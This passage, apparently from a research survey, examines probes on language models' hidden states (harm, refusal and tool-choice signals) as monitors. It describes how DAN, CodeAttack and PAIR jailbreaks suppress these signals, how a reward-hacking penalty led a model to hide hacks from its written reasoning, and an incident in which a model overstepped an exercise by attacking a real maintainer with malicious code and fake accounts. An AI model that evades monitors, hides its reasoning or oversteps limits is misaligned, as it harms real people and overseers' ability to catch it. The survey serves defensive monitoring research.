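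A probe could beat a text baseline at predicting tool calls early without detecting a decision. Hidden states capture the meaning of a request better than word counts do, so the probe could be detecting what the user needs before the model has chosen what to do. A stricter test would use prompts on which two models make opposite choices, as Mishra and colleagues did for refusal, so that no shared feature of the prompt could explain the success of both models' probes.

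## Using reason and verdict signals to monitor a model

A company that runs a model could use reason and verdict signals to catch harmful actions before they take effect. A verdict probe alone can't do this, because the model is about to act on nearly every ordinary request too. A harm probe alone also raises an alarm for every harmful request that the model is about to refuse. Read together, the two signals give four combinations:

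| Harm signal | Verdict signal | Likely situation | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Act | The model recognises the harm and is going ahead | Hold the reply or action and check it |
| High | Decline | An ordinary refusal | Let it stand, but watch for repeated attempts |
| Low | Act | A harmless request, or harm the model has missed | Allow it, but check a sample by other means |
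| Low | Decline | A mistaken refusal, or one with another cause, such as a missing tool | Raise no alarm, but record it |

The six unsafe medical requests that Gemma answered despite an internal signal of harm belong in the top row. A verdict probe would not have flagged them. Neither signal helps when the model doesn't detect the harm, so a monitor also needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's assessment.

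*HARC* gives examples of these combinations at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, from three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN prompts, which ask the model to play a character, left the harm signal high but lowered the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal.

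According to the table, the PAIR prompts should have led to mistaken refusals, but the model answered them. The refusal signal at the end of the prompt therefore does not always predict the verdict, so a monitor should compare it with how the reply begins.

The harm signal often returned once the model started to answer. During the reply, DAN and PAIR produced readings similar to those for openly harmful requests, while CodeAttack produced weaker ones. A monitor that keeps checking the signal during the reply can therefore catch some cases that it missed in the prompt. Part of this later signal may just reflect the harmful text the model has already written, which a classifier run on the reply could also detect. The paper also measures each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaks. In live use, that position isn't known in advance, and a monitor that uses the highest reading from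 a long reply will raise more false alarms.

### A detector built on the harm signal

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built on their harm direction, uses the model's own hidden states to classify a request as harmful or harmless. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text. One test used persuasion prompts, which argue that the model should help, and included only those that had succeeded. With Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly and Llama Guard 17.8%.

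In these cases the model was willing to act, so a detector that only predicted refusals would have missed them. But persuasion was a favourable test for Latent Guard. Across all the tests, Zhao and colleagues describe it as competitive with Llama Guard and better in some cases. Accuracy on harmful prompts also doesn't measure false alarms, since a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%. Latent Guard did well at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused, which is some evidence that it doesn't flag everything that looks alarming. However, such requests are a small and unusual part of what users send.

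Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its harm signal, so Latent Guard can still flag requests that such training moves from the second row of the table to the first. However, the training rewarded the model for answering and did not target the harm signal, so the result doesn't show that the signal would survive an attempt to remove it.

Mishra and colleagues doubt that such monitors do better than the model's own behaviour, because a harm probe adds information only when it disagrees with that behaviour.

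### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector performs poorly when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that one in every 10,000 actions is harmful, and that a monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million actions, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are not. The monitor catches 95 of the harmful actions and raises 9,999 false alarms:

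precision = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. Here, a person who reviewed every alarm would look at about 106 actions for each harmful one they found.

A second signal can change this, depending on how its errors relate to those of the first. In this table, each signal has the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, except in the third row, where the second signal repeats half of the first signal's false alarms:

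| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Both signals, with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both signals, with half the false alarms shared | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Either signal, with independent errors | 99.75 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

If the two signals make independent errors, requiring both to flag an action removes 99% of the false alarms but misses about five more harmful actions. If the signals share half their false alarms, most of the benefit disappears. Two probes on the same hidden state may well share errors, since both could respond to the same alarming words. A separate model that is given only the proposed action is more likely to make different mistakes. It would need to check only the 10,094 actions flagged by the first signal, about 1% of the total, so it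 could be much slower and use much more compute per action.

The verdict signal lets the monitor ignore harmful requests that the model is declining, but it filters out few of the harm probe's false alarms. A model normally answers harmless requests, so most false alarms will come with a verdict to act. If the model answers 97% of the harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags, about 9,700 of the 9,999 false alarms remain. To reduce them, the monitor needs a second measurement of harm.

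Showing that a false-alarm rate is low enough also takes a large test. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million actions. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Most of the datasets used to study harm and refusal contain a few hundred prompts of each kind, so a high AUROC on them can't show that the false-alarm rate is low enough.

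### Reading a tool choice before the call

When a model can use software, a wrong verdict might lead it to issue a refund or send a message that no one can take back. Wu and colleagues tested 12 chat models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and read each model's choice of tool before it wrote the call. For each tool, they took two or three requests that needed it and averaged the model's hidden states at the last prompt token. They then matched each new request to the tool whose average had the highest cosine similarity with the request's hidden state.

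The eight models with at least 4 billion parameters were also steered from one tool towards another by adding the difference between the two tools' averages. They then called the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of the pairs tested, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. The method had trouble with similar tools and never switched a call between "send_email" and "send_message". In a test with real software functions, it usually reached the right subject area, such as finance, but reached the right function in only about a third of pairs. A monitor may depend on this kind of distinction, for example between looking up a payment and reversing it.

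The reading can also differ from what the model does. In pretrained Gemma and Llama models, it often identified the tool a request needed even though the models were poor at calling tools. The reading is therefore partly a reason signal. This fits the researchers' finding that a text encoder could identify the right tool from the request alone.

Wu and colleagues also used the averages to predict mistakes. A call was more likely to be wrong when the request was about equally close to two tools. In one test of 30 requests on Gemma 3 4B, the method misclassified only one, labeling a scheduling request as a note, and that request had the smallest gap between its two closest tools. Across four models, the gap predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78, and in three of them it did better than the model's confidence in its first token. The gap is too weak a predictor for blocking calls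 automatically, but the system could use it to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate probes for a model's need for a tool and its decision to call one, using arithmetic and factual questions. It scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The decision probe reached at least 0.4 across many layers and token positions in nearly every model, and the signal was clearest in the late layers near the end of the prompt. Sun and colleagues used their tool-need probe to improve the models' decisions by inserting a short sentence into the output based on the probe's prediction.

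The four-way table therefore has a counterpart for tools, with the need for a tool replacing harm. If the need signal is high but the model makes no call, it could be about to guess at a calculation it can't do. Reading the hidden state early is less useful for blocking a dangerous call, because the surrounding software can inspect the finished call before running it. The hidden state is more useful as a second source of evidence for checking whether the call fits how the model interpreted the request.

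### Training harm and refusal to move together

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, one response is to train it so that recognition leads to refusal. *HARC* is named after this method, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Let p_harm be the cosine between the harm direction and the hidden state at the end of the request, and p_ref the cosine between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the last marker before the reply. For a harmful prompt, training tries to minimise:

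loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

The target reading is m. If m is 0.5 and a DAN prompt has a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of −0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.6, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive reading. The same method applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The formula doesn't link the two signals directly, but they come to move together because training raises both on the same prompts.

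The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The first column of figures averages four kinds of jailbreak, including CodeAttack:

| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | CodeAttack alone | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
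| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC made both models much harder to jailbreak without making them refuse more of these harmless requests. The harm and refusal signals may not account for all of the improvement, though. Unlike the ordinary fine-tuning it was compared with, HARC also penalises changes to the model's output on harmless prompts, and that penalty could explain much of the difference in mistaken refusals.

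The method had little effect on CodeAttack because training strengthens a harm signal that is already present, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. The gain was larger in Llama-3.1-70B, where CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. Someone who can change the model's weights can undo the protection by training on about 160 harmful examples.

HARC also makes a model harder to monitor. In the original Llama, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and most distinct in the late layers. HARC deliberately trains the layers where they are most distinct, 25 to 28 in Llama, and afterwards the two directions are much more alike in those layers and the ones that follow. A monitor that relied on the difference between harm and refusal would then have a weaker signal. The earlier layers change little, but the two directions were already less distinct in the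 middle of the network. A company may have to choose between a model that more often refuses requests it recognises as harmful and one whose failures to refuse them are easier to detect.

### Why written reasoning is not enough

Training can make a reasoning model's chain of thought less informative, even though it seems like the simplest place to look for a harmful intention. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing the task as intended.

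Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

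The reasoning still mentioned 63.6% of hacks at the end, down from 88.8%. Hacking vocabulary fell much more, so the model probably also used fewer or less obvious words for the hacks it did mention. A monitor that searched for particular words would have lost more of its ability to detect hacks than one that read for meaning. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

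Reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such a penalty. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that it instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

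In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then gave the model each edited summary and either let it continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

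With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, since the mismatch was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

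The written reasoning gave limited warning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated, for example that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Such reasoning can get past a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident involving Mythos 5 in which, according to Anthropic's analysis, the monitor the company uses to review a model's work afterwards would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the faulty reasoning appeared to justify it.

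These experiments compare the model's actions with its answers and written reasoning, which leaves two explanations for the mismatch. The model may have represented the harm during the attack and gone ahead anyway, as in the top row of the table, and a harm probe could have caught it. Or it may have assessed the harm only when someone asked, in which case the probe would have found little during the attack. Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar when numbers for line length appeared in their lens only after they asked for the length. Reading the harm signal when the model submits the code would help distinguish these explanations.

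A monitor could also pause the model before each risky action and ask it separately whether the action would be harmful and out of bounds. This might work when the model has plenty of evidence that its target is real, but it probably wouldn't have worked in the original incident. Without the added information, Mythos 5 usually didn't say that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, so the monitor would often have received a reassuring answer.

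### New kinds of input and training against a probe

A probe's threshold can stop working when a model moves from one task to another. Rodríguez and colleagues found that harm scores were usually lower when models used tools than in ordinary chat. Suppose the scores for harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and a threshold set on chat gives 95% detection and 1% false alarms. If tool use lowers every score by one standard deviation, detection falls to 74% and false alarms to about 0.04%. The AUROC would not change, because the scores stay in the same order. A company therefore needs to measure detection and false alarms at its chosen threshold in each setting where the model works.

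Resetting the threshold can't help if the signal is missing, as with CodeAttack. *HARC* suggests including disguised requests when computing the directions, so that they cover more of the forms harm can take. This helps only with disguises that researchers know about, and a determined attacker may find a way around any monitor.

Further training also changes the model. *HARC* recomputes its directions every 200 training steps because the old ones gradually stop matching the hidden states. A monitoring probe needs similar upkeep, including new tests after each round of training.

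Using the probe's score as a training target is riskier. If a developer penalises a model whenever the harm signal is high and the model acts anyway, the model could lower the penalty by declining, which is the intended result. It could also keep acting and represent the harm along a different direction, or stop recognising the harm. The alarms would stop in all three cases, so the probe could no longer show whether the training had worked. Google's training run had a similar result in text, where words about hacking became rarer while signs of hacking increased.

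A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the monitoring probe out of training and judging the result by the model's behavior. If training has to use one probe, a second one built from different prompts can serve as a check. This check is only partial because both probes may read the same direction, in which case training that hides a signal from one may also hide it from the other.
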